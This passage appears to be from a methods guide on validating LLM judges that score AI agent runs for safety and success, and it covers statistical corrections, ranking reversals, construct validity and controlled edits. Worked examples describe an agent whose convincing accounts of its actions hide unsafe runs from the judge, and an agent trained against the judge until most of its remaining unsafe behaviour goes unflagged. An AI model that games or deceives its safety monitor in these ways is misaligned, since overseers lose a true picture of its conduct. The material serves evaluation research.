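Thirty labels may be enough for common outcomes but too few for rare ones. At an unsafe rate of 2%, a random sample of 30 contains no unsafe runs more than half the time, so the correction has no examples of unsafe runs that the judge missed. PPI also treats the judge as perfect when people and the judge agree on every labelled record. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary records per condition, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

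The rule about tuning matters because PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on fresh runs as on the labelled ones. After the prompt rewrite described earlier, the judge flags 36 of the 300 labelled runs and people flag 30, so plain PPI subtracts two percentage points from the judge's rate. If the new prompt makes no difference on fresh runs, the judge still flags 10% of them, and the team reports 8% when the true rate is 10%.

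Arawjo's case for always correcting rests partly on a test with 860 student essays on four topics, already scored by trained raters. The raters' scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six LLM judges agreed with the raters reasonably well (weighted κ = 0.66 on 30 essays per topic), but the judges' raw scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. After correction with PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a false difference 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

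Higher agreement does not remove this risk. In his simulations of yes-or-no scores, a judge with a κ of 0.81 could still produce false findings 37% of the time. For graded scores, the risk was greatest at a weighted κ between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with a small constant bias and little random error agrees closely with people, but having less random error also makes the bias more likely to produce a statistically significant difference that isn't real.

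## Comparing agents and scoring new ones

Developers often want to know which of several agents is safer, and a biased judge can still be used to find out. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two agents, its raw rates put them in the right order but understate the gap between them, just as they understate changes in a single agent. With the invented judge, agents with true rates of 20% and 10% would have raw rates of 16.7% and 10%. For comparing agents, having similar error rates across agents matters more than having low ones.

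### When the judge misses more for one agent

Suppose the invented team tests two agents that are each unsafe in 20% of runs. The judge clears 96.7% of safe runs for both. But it catches 85% of the first agent's unsafe runs and only 55% of the second's, perhaps because the second agent gives more convincing accounts of what it has done. The raw rates are

first agent: 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.0333 × 0.80 = 19.7%

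second agent: 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.0333 × 0.80 = 13.7%

The second agent looks safer because the judge misses more of its unsafe runs. Scoring more runs makes the false result more convincing. With 5,000 runs of each agent, the raw gap is 6.0 ± 1.5 points.

A validation study that pools the agents would not reveal the problem. Suppose people label 75 random runs of each agent and call 15 of each agent's runs unsafe. The judge catches 13 of the first agent's unsafe runs and 8 of the second's. Pooled sensitivity is 21 / 30, or 70%, the same as in the team's original study, and pooled agreement is about 91%. A judge that caught 70% of both agents' unsafe runs would produce the same pooled figures but no false gap between the agents.

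Reporting sensitivity separately for each agent is better, but a small study can still miss the difference. With 15 unsafe runs per agent, the interval for the true 30-point difference is

30 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 15 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 15) = 30 ± 31 points

A study of this size would detect the difference slightly less than half the time. Detecting it in four studies out of five would take about 35 unsafe runs, or 175 random runs, per agent.

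### One set of labels for several agents

Because labels are expensive, a team may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and use them to correct every agent's score. Fiedler warns against doing this by default. In the example, a Rogan–Gladen correction with the pooled error rates changes the two agents' scores from 19.7% and 13.7% to 24.5% and 15.5%. The agents are actually equally unsafe, but the correction widens the gap between their scores from six points to nine because it divides the gap by Youden's J.

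PPI++ has the same problem. Fiedler considers a team that has labels only for agent C and wants to score agent A. The PPI++ estimate is people's rate for C plus λ times the difference between the judge's rates for A and C. If the judge's error rates are the same for both agents, its rates differ by J times the true difference, so the estimate is unbiased only if λ = 1/J. With that weight, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction and magnifies any mismatch in the same way.

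His proposed check is ΔJ, the difference between the judge's J for one agent and its J for the other, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the agents should not share labels. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, for example because the sample is too small to detect a large difference. In the example, the true ΔJ is 0.30, but with 75 labelled runs per agent the interval is 0.30 ± 0.32, which includes zero.

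ΔJ can also be zero when the judge's error rates differ between agents, because J depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge has 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for one agent, and 70% and 95% for another. J is 0.65 for both. But if both agents are unsafe in 20% of runs, the judge would flag 33% of the first agent's runs as unsafe and 18% of the second's. So a team should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

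Fiedler also tested shared labels on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, where the true answers are known. He compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in two subjects. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, were:

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| ΔJ (95% interval) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
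| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −8.9 (−16 to −3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+6 to +24) | −0.9 (−8 to +6) |

In biology, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared-label estimate was −21.8. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the lead. The ΔJ interval was a clear warning in biology, but in mathematics it included zero even though the shared correction put Qwen ahead with high confidence when the models were practically level.

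The biology case is extreme because Mistral Large's J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, barely better than guessing, and these were exam answers rather than agent runs. The mathematics case is more worrying for ordinary use because J was moderate for both models and the recommended check detected no problem.

### Three rankings of the same web agents

AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues' collection of web-agent runs, shows how such errors affect real rankings. They took 351 tasks from five benchmarks, covering shopping sites, forums, maps, the open web and office software. They ran agents built on four models that were current in early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The Llama agent skipped the 100 visual tasks because the model cannot process images, and it timed out on two others, leaving 1,302 runs in total.

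Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the runs. For each run, they judged whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They settled disagreements by discussion. Only the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena had a second annotator, who agreed with the first on 89.3% of success labels. There is therefore no evidence on whether the labels are equally reliable for the other agents. The later re-check by Rosset and colleagues suggests that some success labels are wrong.

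Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the benchmarks' own rules and with 12 LLM judges. Side effects were much harder to judge than success. Experts agreed with a judge built on GPT-4o mini on only about 7% of the runs it flagged for side effects, compared with just over 60% of the runs it marked as successful.

Success rates on WebArena depended heavily on who or what did the scoring:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
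|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated every agent, and the rules underestimated them all. If each scorer's error had been the same for every agent, the ranking would have been correct. But the judge overestimated Qwen by 19 points and the others by only five to nine, which caused the reversal of GPT-4o and Qwen mentioned earlier. The rules caused the same reversal by underestimating GPT-4o by 17 points and Qwen by four. They also reduced Claude's lead over Qwen from 22 points to one.

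The published rates imply 78 runs for each of GPT-4o and Qwen, so the reversals are based on few runs. Experts counted 33 successes for GPT-4o and 26 for Qwen. The counts were 39 and 41 with the judge, and 20 and 23 with the rules. The experts' nine-point gap has an interval of roughly ±15 points if the runs are independent, so their ranking of the two agents might change on new tasks. The table is good evidence that a scorer can reverse the order on a fixed set of runs, but weaker evidence about which agent is better.

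The errors also varied by benchmark. On WorkArena++, a set of multi-step office tasks, the judge underestimated GPT-4o (11.5% against the experts' 18.4%) and Llama (5.8% against 9.2%). The rules ranked Qwen first there, although the experts ranked it third.

The automated scorers ranked agents more reliably when the gaps between them were large. On WebArena, experts put Claude 33 points ahead of Llama, and both scorers also ranked Claude first and Llama last. The judge's error differed by up to 14 points between agents and the rules' error by up to 20, so measuring gaps smaller than these differences on that benchmark would have required human labels for each agent.

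### Record-level agreement and rankings

A high agreement rate does not guarantee a correct ranking, because the ranking also depends on which records the errors fall on. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, demonstrate this for pairwise judging, in which a judge sees two texts and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many such picks into a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every text a strength θ and sets

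chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the stronger wins 52.5% of the time. A wrong pick is almost as likely as a right one, so it barely changes the estimated strengths. If the texts differ by 3, the stronger wins 95% of the time, so a wrong pick is strong evidence in the wrong direction.

Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all picked the human's winner on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. When more of a judge's errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality, its ranking correlated much less with the true one, even though it did better on close pairs.

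Six language models that ranked school texts by readability showed a similar pattern. When the two texts in a pair swapped places, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. But the two models' rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's verdicts changed mainly on pairs whose texts were close in readability. Across all six models, on both these texts and a collection of student essays, consistency on far-apart pairs predicted the quality of the ranking much better than overall consistency did. That comparison has only 12 data points, and none involves an agent.

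However, a developer choosing between two leading agents usually faces a close pair, so errors on close pairs determine which agent ranks higher. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that such pairs will matter more as judges improve.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how rankings hold up with real votes. They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they wrote them down before collecting the main results. Five judges re-scored 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of single answers from nine chat systems, so the study does not cover agent runs. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings match, from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for reversed ones.

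| Judge | κ with human votes | τ with human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

Han and Kim hypothesized that rankings stay stable when agreement on single verdicts is low, and predicted a median κ below 0.6 and a median τ above 0.8. The median κ was 0.217, but the median τ was only 0.667, so the results did not support their hypothesis.

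A scorer with low agreement could still rank systems well. Haiku's κ of 0.266 is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, but it ordered 34 of 36 pairs of systems as the voters did. Each human label was a single user's vote, and much of the noise in these votes averages out over the hundred or so comparisons for each pair, but errors that favour a particular system don't. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all rated their own provider's systems higher than voters did, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. On the 23 pairs where voters had a clear preference, Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 and was right on seven of those, which is no better than chance.

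τ is imprecise with nine systems. Han and Kim found that randomly placed errors could have produced each judge's τ, so the rankings alone cannot prove that the errors were systematic. They also dropped a planned sixth judge for practical reasons, after seeing the results for the three Anthropic models.

Record-level agreement still has some value for choosing a judge. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected human labels for 931 runs by four phone agents and scored the same runs with 30 combinations of judging method and language model. More accurate judges ranked the agents' success rates more like people did. The correlation between accuracy and ranking quality was 0.89, while the correlation between precision and ranking quality was 0.00. A judge can reach high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, but it will then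 underestimate the agents' success rates by different amounts.

This correlation mostly separates good judges from poor ones, and doesn't show that a good judge ranks two similar agents correctly. The orderings apparently covered 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, so distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones also raised a judge's correlation. Wang and colleagues warn that misjudging 10–15% of runs can shift rankings substantially.

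### Agents that the study did not include

Benchmarks outlive the models in their validation studies, and developers soon use the same judge on agents that nobody has labelled. *iOSWorld* provides a rare check of what happens then. Its main validation used the 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier. A later check added 32 runs each by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini:

| Agent | Runs | Agreement (95% interval) | κ |
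|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 128 | 89% (82–93%) | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32 | 81% (65–91%) | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 75% (58–87%) | 0.49 |

*iOSWorld* concludes that the judge generalises beyond Opus, and attributes the lower κs partly to the small samples and to having one annotator per run. A small sample makes κ less certain but does not bias it much in either direction, so it is a weak explanation for two low values. The 64 extra runs show that the judge retains some skill on the new agents, but because the intervals overlap, they can't show whether it is less accurate on those agents than on Opus.

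The direction of the errors matters more for a ranking. The judge was stricter than people on both new agents. It passed 13 of Gemini's runs, while people passed 15, and 11 of GPT-5.4 Mini's, while people passed 13. For Opus, the published figures conflict. The judge passed 39.1% of the runs. One table gives a human pass rate of 35.2%, which would make the judge lenient, but the error counts in two other tables imply that people passed 52 of the 128 runs, or 40.6%, which would make it slightly strict.

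On the benchmark, Opus leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 51.9% to 46.6% when both agents get screenshots and a text description of the screen. If the judge inflated Opus's score by six points more than Sonnet's, correcting for it would reverse that order. People labelled none of Sonnet's runs, so their labels can't rule this out. A six-point correction would make little difference to Opus's lead over GPT-5.4 Mini, which scored 15.8%.

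*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It tests whether chat assistants act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. People rated 60 responses from five models in three kinds of situation, or about four for each combination of model and situation. Harfi and colleagues acknowledge that these groups are too small to support a κ for each model. Even with the three situations combined, the interval for the judge's agreement with people runs from 25% to 84% for GPT-5.5 (four of seven responses) and from 43% to 90% for Qwen3.5-397B (eight of 11).

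They argue that the judge is still calibrated well enough for comparing overall pass rates. But the benchmark compares models, so it needs the per-model evidence that is missing. Their own test with other judges is also a reason for caution. They used GPT-5.4 as the judge, then re-scored responses from seven models with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 ranked first overall with GPT-5.4 as judge, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first with each of the others. On the hardest of the three situations, GPT-5.5 ranked first with every judge, but its lead shrank from 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 to 8.2 and 5.0 with the other two.

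Harfi and colleagues consider this consistent with GPT-5.4 mildly preferring the style of a related model. The re-scoring shows that the judges score the models differently, but it can't show which judge is right because people did not validate the other two judges.

### New tasks and new versions of the judge

The judge's errors can also change with the tasks. In *iOSWorld*, the judge made three errors on the 26 single-app Opus runs, all false passes, and five errors on the 58 multi-app runs, all false failures. If those rates held, the judge would overestimate the same agent's pass rate by about 12 points on a benchmark of single-app tasks and underestimate it by about nine points on one of multi-app tasks. These counts are very small, but they show how errors that nearly cancel in the original mix of tasks may not cancel in another.

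The judge's error rate also depended on what it had to check. Its verdicts matched people's on all 27 criteria about taps and selections, but differed on 15% of criteria about whether the agent had reported the right answer. The same judge would probably score a benchmark with more reporting tasks less accurately.

Replacing the judge's model can have larger effects than changing the tasks. *iOSWorld* uses GPT-5.4 Mini as its judge. When the full GPT-5.4 scored the same 128 runs, κ fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and the pass rate from 39.1% to 20.3%. The larger model wrongly failed 27 runs and wrongly passed one. A team that upgraded to it would have seen every agent appear to get worse, and could not have compared the new scores with the old.

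### Agents trained against the scorer

Developers increasingly use a judge's verdict as the reward in training. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour the judge scores highly, including unsafe behaviour it fails to detect. The agent's later runs will therefore differ from those in the validation study in how often the judge scores unsafe behaviour as safe.

Suppose the invented team trains its agent to avoid being flagged. Before training, 1,000 runs contain 70 unsafe runs that the judge catches, 30 that it misses, and 30 safe runs that it wrongly flags. Training removes nine tenths of the behaviour that leads to flags, right or wrong, and leaves the rest alone:

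| Per 1,000 runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and flagged | 70 | 7 |
| Unsafe and missed | 30 | 30 |
| Safe but flagged | 30 | 3 |
| Raw unsafe rate | 10% | 1% |
| True unsafe rate | 10% | 3.7% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 70% | 19% |

The agent has become safer, but the judge greatly overestimates the improvement. Correcting the new rate with the old error rates gives −3.5%, which is impossible and so at least shows that there is a problem. In practice, training may also increase the kinds of unsafe behaviour that the judge misses, which would make the true rate higher than in this example. A milder version of the effect occurs without any training if a developer tries many prompts for an agent and keeps the one that the judge scores best.

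A better judge reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with different judges as the reward and report that judges that scored higher on their benchmark produced better agents. But even a good judge's error rates are measured on runs from before the training.

### Which re-checks restore the claim

How much new labelling a team needs depends on what has changed:

| Change | Re-check |
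|---|---|
| New agent | Label a random sample of its runs and estimate the judge's errors for that agent |
| New tasks | Label a random sample from the new tasks, with enough runs of each main type |
| New judge model or prompt | Run the new judge on the records that people have already labelled |
| Agent trained or selected on the judge's scores | Label fresh runs from after the training, including many that the judge did not flag |

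A new judge is the cheapest case, because the team can reuse the human labels and pay only for computing. The team needs to record which judge version produced each published score, and to re-score old agents with the new judge before comparing them with new ones. If it tries several judges on the same labels and keeps the best, it needs fresh labels to measure that judge's accuracy.

A few dozen runs from a new agent can expose a judge that fails badly, but they can't show that the judge's errors match those for older agents. To establish that two sensitivities near 70% differ by no more than about ten points, a team would need around 160 unsafe runs from each agent. If 20% of runs are unsafe, that requires around 800 random runs per agent.

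Estimating each agent's rate separately usually takes less labelling, because it does not require the scorer's errors to match across agents. For the two equally unsafe agents, the team could label 75 random runs of each and apply PPI++ to each agent with its own labels. The estimated gap would be centred on zero, with an interval of about ±9 points, whereas the raw scores gave a false gap of 6.0 ± 1.5 points. Around 250 labels per agent would narrow the interval to about ±5 points. If both agents attempt the same tasks, Fiedler recommends keeping the paired runs together when bootstrapping the comparison.

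He also recommends that papers state whether agents shared labels and report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each agent, with intervals. If those figures are poor or differ between agents, he advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result. The invented team would then report that 75 labels per agent can't separate the two agents, and leave them unranked until it has labelled more.

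## Whether the human labels measure what is claimed

If the hypothetical team labels enough runs to separate its two agents, it will know which agent people label unsafe less often. To conclude that this agent is safer, the team must also show that the labels measure safety, which it can't do by collecting more labels of the same kind.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem because they test qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They often cite papers on it by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) and by Samuel Messick (1995). In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain construct validity as the question of whether an instrument measures the intended construct or something that only correlates with it. They add that the modern treatment assigns validity to an interpretation of scores rather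 than to the instrument alone.

A judge can therefore be valid for one purpose but not another. If the company's policy forbids some harmless actions and permits some harmful ones, the hypothetical judge could be good for counting policy violations but poor for counting runs that harm customers. Readers can't tell whether the evidence is sufficient until the team states which it claims to count.

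Agreement with human labels is one kind of evidence. Other kinds test the labels as well as the scorer:

- *Content.* Experts who did not write the rubric check whether it covers the construct and contains nothing irrelevant.
- *Relation to outcomes.* Researchers check whether scores go with things that the construct should affect. If the labels capture safety, customers in runs labelled unsafe should complain or ask for corrections more often than other customers.
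- *Response to deliberate changes.* Researchers alter the construct in a record and leave the rest alone, which should change the score. They also alter other features and leave the construct alone, which should not.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Suppose the team turned the company's policy into a checklist of forbidden changes to orders for the annotators and the judge to use. The policy also forbids telling one customer another's address, but the checklist omits this. In 12 of the 261 runs that both the annotators and the judge labeled safe, the agent gave a customer someone else's address.

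Agreement and κ remain at 94% and 0.67, because the 12 runs count as matches. But the true number of unsafe runs is 42 rather than 30, so the unsafe rate is 14% and the judge's sensitivity falls from 70% to 50%. Extra annotators or access to the order database wouldn't reveal the missed runs, because the address is already in the transcript and the checklist has no item for it. PPI++ would return 10%, the unsafe rate under the checklist's definition.

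A more precise checklist can raise agreement between annotators while making their labels a worse measure of what the study claims to measure. If the rule were that a run is safe whenever the customer typed "yes" before the change, annotators would have little to disagree about. But they would also pass a run in which the agent misstated the refund and the customer agreed to the wrong amount.

### The case for expert agreement

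Some researchers treat agreement with experts as evidence of validity in itself. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy et al., 2026) tests how well language models help design English lessons for second-language learners. Its 1,000 tasks include planning an activity and giving feedback. An LLM judge marks each response pass or fail on every rubric criterion.

The judge reached a κ of 0.746 with the majority vote of teaching practitioners on 326 criteria. Practitioners agreed much less with each other (Krippendorff's α of 0.36), though Edgell and colleagues note that the two figures are not directly comparable. They cite Messick for the view that validity depends on how well interpretations of scores correspond to real-world phenomena, not on perfect consensus among raters. On that basis they call the κ "strong validity evidence".

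The inference is reasonable up to a point. Experienced practitioners can recognise good teaching material. They differ in severity and training, so a single verdict is noisy, but a majority vote cancels much of the noise and leaves what they perceive in common. A judge that matches the majority is then responding to the same quality. Expert opinion may be the best standard available for a construct like this one.

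*L2-Bench* also reports evidence about content. In a separate part of the study, 221 practitioners from 45 countries rated the tasks 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity (target 4.0) and the criteria 4.18 for adequacy (target 3.5). A similar review might have shown the invented team that its checklist was incomplete.

The inference assumes that practitioners' shared judgments reflect quality accurately. But the practitioners and the judge had the same rubric and the same expert reference answer for each task. If both rewarded resemblance to that answer, they would agree in marking down a response that taught the point well in another way. Practitioners may also share professional habits that don't help learners, and a majority vote would preserve the effect of those habits on the labels.

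As an internal check, people scored the expert reference answers, which met only 80.9% of the criteria. Edgell and colleagues expected nearly 100% and attribute the shortfall to the complexity of the construct. It could equally mean that some criteria are badly worded, some reference answers are incomplete, or raters made mistakes. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and the κ doesn't help to choose between them.

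The study is good evidence that the judge applies these criteria much as practitioners do. Together with the ratings of tasks and criteria, it is some evidence that the scores reflect practitioners' opinion of a response. Edgell and colleagues excluded learning outcomes, so a school that chose the top-ranked model because it expected its students to learn more English would be relying on a claim they did not test.

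### Passing tests and merging code

Researchers can check a scorer against a decision that matters in practice, even when the scorer uses tests rather than a judge. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs SWE-bench Verified, says the benchmark's scorer runs two sets of tests on the agent's patch. One set should start to pass once the issue is fixed, and the other should keep passing.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's tests with the judgment of project maintainers, who decide which contributions to merge into the main code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 contributions written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these contributions had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that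 the projects had once merged, and approved only 68% of them. They were not told who had written each contribution.

METR treats that 68% as a perfect score, so an agent whose solutions maintainers would merge for 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The two gaps imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged its solutions to about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By that calculation, maintainers would reject about 60% of passing patches before the adjustment and about 42% after it.

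The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as overly strict with AI-written code as with human code. It also relies on an approval rate estimated from only 47 human solutions, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 80%. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap is therefore well established, but its size is uncertain, ranging from about 15 points if the true approval rate is 54% to about 29 points if it is 80%.

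Whether the gap counts against the tests depends on what people use them to claim. Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

| Reason for rejection | What it implies about the tests |
|---|---|
| The patch does not fix the issue, or has bugs | The tests missed a failure they should have caught |
| The patch breaks other code | The same, if the damage is to behaviour that the tests should protect |
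| The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | The tests do not check this |

The last reason is evidence against the broad claim that an agent with a score of 60% could resolve 60% of a project's real issues, but not against the narrower claim that a patch fixes the issue. METR criticizes the broader claim, which it calls the "naive interpretation". Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches than its predecessor that passed the tests but didn't fix the issue. Claude 4 Opus's improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet was mostly in patches that now passed the tests but had poor code quality.

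The maintainers' merge decisions are also an imperfect measure of mergeability. The decisions were hypothetical and concerned old issues, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. Agents had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, or that the benchmark is useless for comparing models. Newer models may also do better.

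### Testing a judge with controlled edits

A team can often learn something sooner by editing records than by waiting for outcomes. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, which they call invariance, and change its verdict when a small edit alters the construct, which they call construct sensitivity.

A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity, because a useless judge can have one without the other. It can be perfectly invariant by giving every record the same score, as a program that calls every run safe does, or perfectly sensitive by changing its verdict after any edit. Most research on judge bias tests only invariance, for instance by checking whether a longer answer gets a higher score.

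Their experiment was meant to measure whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If the claim is that a method may improve performance in one river basin, scope edits extend it to more cases, such as all basins, and strength edits make it more definite, for example by deleting "may". Control edits change only the style, word order or formatting.

One language model wrote the edits and another checked them. Chen and colleagues had three human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict, so the experiment did not just compare models with models. The annotators did not know which sentence in each pair had been edited. They confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the construct and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged.

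Two of the five kinds of control edit, both of which added length, were excluded because annotators disagreed too often about whether they changed the meaning. In one batch, one annotator judged that an added explanatory phrase changed the claim in 32 of 46 pairs, while the other two almost never did. Losing these controls probably makes the judges look more stable than they are, since length is a known source of bias.

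Seven LLM judges from different companies graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the control edits. On average:

| Kind of edit | Judges kept their verdict | Judges changed their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Construct unchanged | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Construct changed | 68.1% | 31.9% |

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the changes to the construct. Across judges, the detection rate was 38.3% for a wider scope, 26.2% for a stronger commitment and 21.0% for the removal of a hedge. A cut-off that allowed more false reactions would have raised these figures. A judge may also detect a change that is too small to move its score. But a judge that responds to fewer than a third of the changes that people recognised is a poor instrument for this construct, however stable its verdicts are.

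Agreement with human votes can fail to reveal that an automated judge ignores what the answers say. Chen and colleagues built a predictor that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation. On MT-Bench, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, it chose the answer people preferred 67.4% of the time. People may have preferred those features themselves, or better answers may tend to have them, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

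These items were single scientific claims, so the 31.9% is weak evidence about judges of agent runs. The invented team could still use the same method. It could take 100 safe runs in which the customer confirmed a return before the agent recorded it. In one copy of each run, the team would move the confirmation to after the return, which makes the run unsafe. In another copy, it would reword the confirmation. If the judge flagged 70 of the 100 unsafe copies, the interval would be 60–78%, narrower than the 52–83% from the 30 real unsafe runs.

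That figure would cover only one kind of violation, and edited violations may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The team also has to base its edits on the policy, not the checklist. The checklist leaves out giving out an address, so a team working from it would never write a copy in which the agent does that, and the test wouldn't reveal the omission.

### When the error follows the treatment

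A scorer that measures the wrong construct can still compare two conditions correctly if its error is the same in both. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case where the error grew with the treatment. Three agents planned a trip together: a planner, a booking agent and an advisor. The experiment gave some of them wrong information, such as the wrong city in the booking agent's instructions.

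In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent saw everything the others wrote. An LLM judge compared their outputs with six facts about the trip and flagged any statement incompatible with a fact. The average share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with full sharing. An earlier version of the study reported a similar rise and called it contamination, meaning agents picked up false beliefs from their teammates.

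But a planner that writes "the booking agent says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has mentioned a wrong city without believing it. The judge flagged such sentences too. Rodrigues had three other LLM judges label whether each output asserted a wrong value as its own or only attributed it to another source:

| What the score counts | Increase with full sharing (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Original judge's flags | +0.265 (0.225 to 0.305) |
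| Wrong values asserted or attributed | +0.200 (0.152 to 0.247) |
| Wrong values only attributed | +0.220 (0.153 to 0.288) |
| Wrong values asserted | −0.021 (−0.046 to +0.004) |

Nearly all of the increase came from agents reporting a teammate's mistake. Of the 50 outputs by the planner and advisor under full sharing, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and one gave the right city. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

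A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. The planner and advisor wrote five of every eight outputs that the judge scored, and a wrong city affects two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If each of those outputs reports the booking agent's mistake, the score rises by

5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208

without any agent adopting a false belief. The observed rise from this source was 0.204. Agents can report only the mistakes they see, so the more they share, the higher the score. A developer who used it to choose a design would favour agents that hide their disagreements.

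The original judge might well have passed a conventional validation study, because people given the same instruction, to mark any statement that contradicts a fact, would presumably have marked the same sentences. When Rodrigues counted both asserted and attributed values, the three new judges agreed fairly well with the original one (κ = 0.71). The original judge mostly followed its prompt, but marking every statement that contradicts a fact does not measure hallucination in the sense that the study claimed.

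The corrected result still lacks a human check because annotators have not yet labeled a planned sample of 120 outputs. It also rests on only ten trials with full sharing. The asserted score responds to errors in general, since it rose by 0.120 when the experiment supplied wrong information. But 97% of that increase came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong values, so the increase doesn't show that the judges would detect a teammate adopting a wrong value.

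In later trials with new judges (40 trials per condition), full sharing lowered the asserted rate by 0.051 if two judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 if either judge's label was enough. Some agents may therefore have adopted false values. Even the higher estimate is far below the original 0.265, so the claim that most of the original effect came from reporting seems to hold for this experiment, though other teams of agents may behave differently.

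### A judge that agrees with itself

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) scored 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench in several ways. Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. An LLM judge built on GPT-4.1 mini read the transcript without the key or the company's policy. Many deployed services use a judge this way. The judge scored every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs.

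The published counts give the full table:

| | Native scoring: pass | Native scoring: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 1,136 | 929 | 2,065 |
| Judge: fail | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| Total | 1,153 | 1,007 | 2,160 |

The judge passed nearly everything, so two of its verdicts would match about 90% of the time by chance. Even so, the κ between its repeated verdicts is about 0.8, which makes it reliable, but its κ with native scoring is about 0.07.

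Two scorers that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy, and the conversation ended politely. Native scoring failed the run because the database was wrong, but the judge passed it. If the judge were measuring how pleasant the conversation was, its verdict might have been correct.

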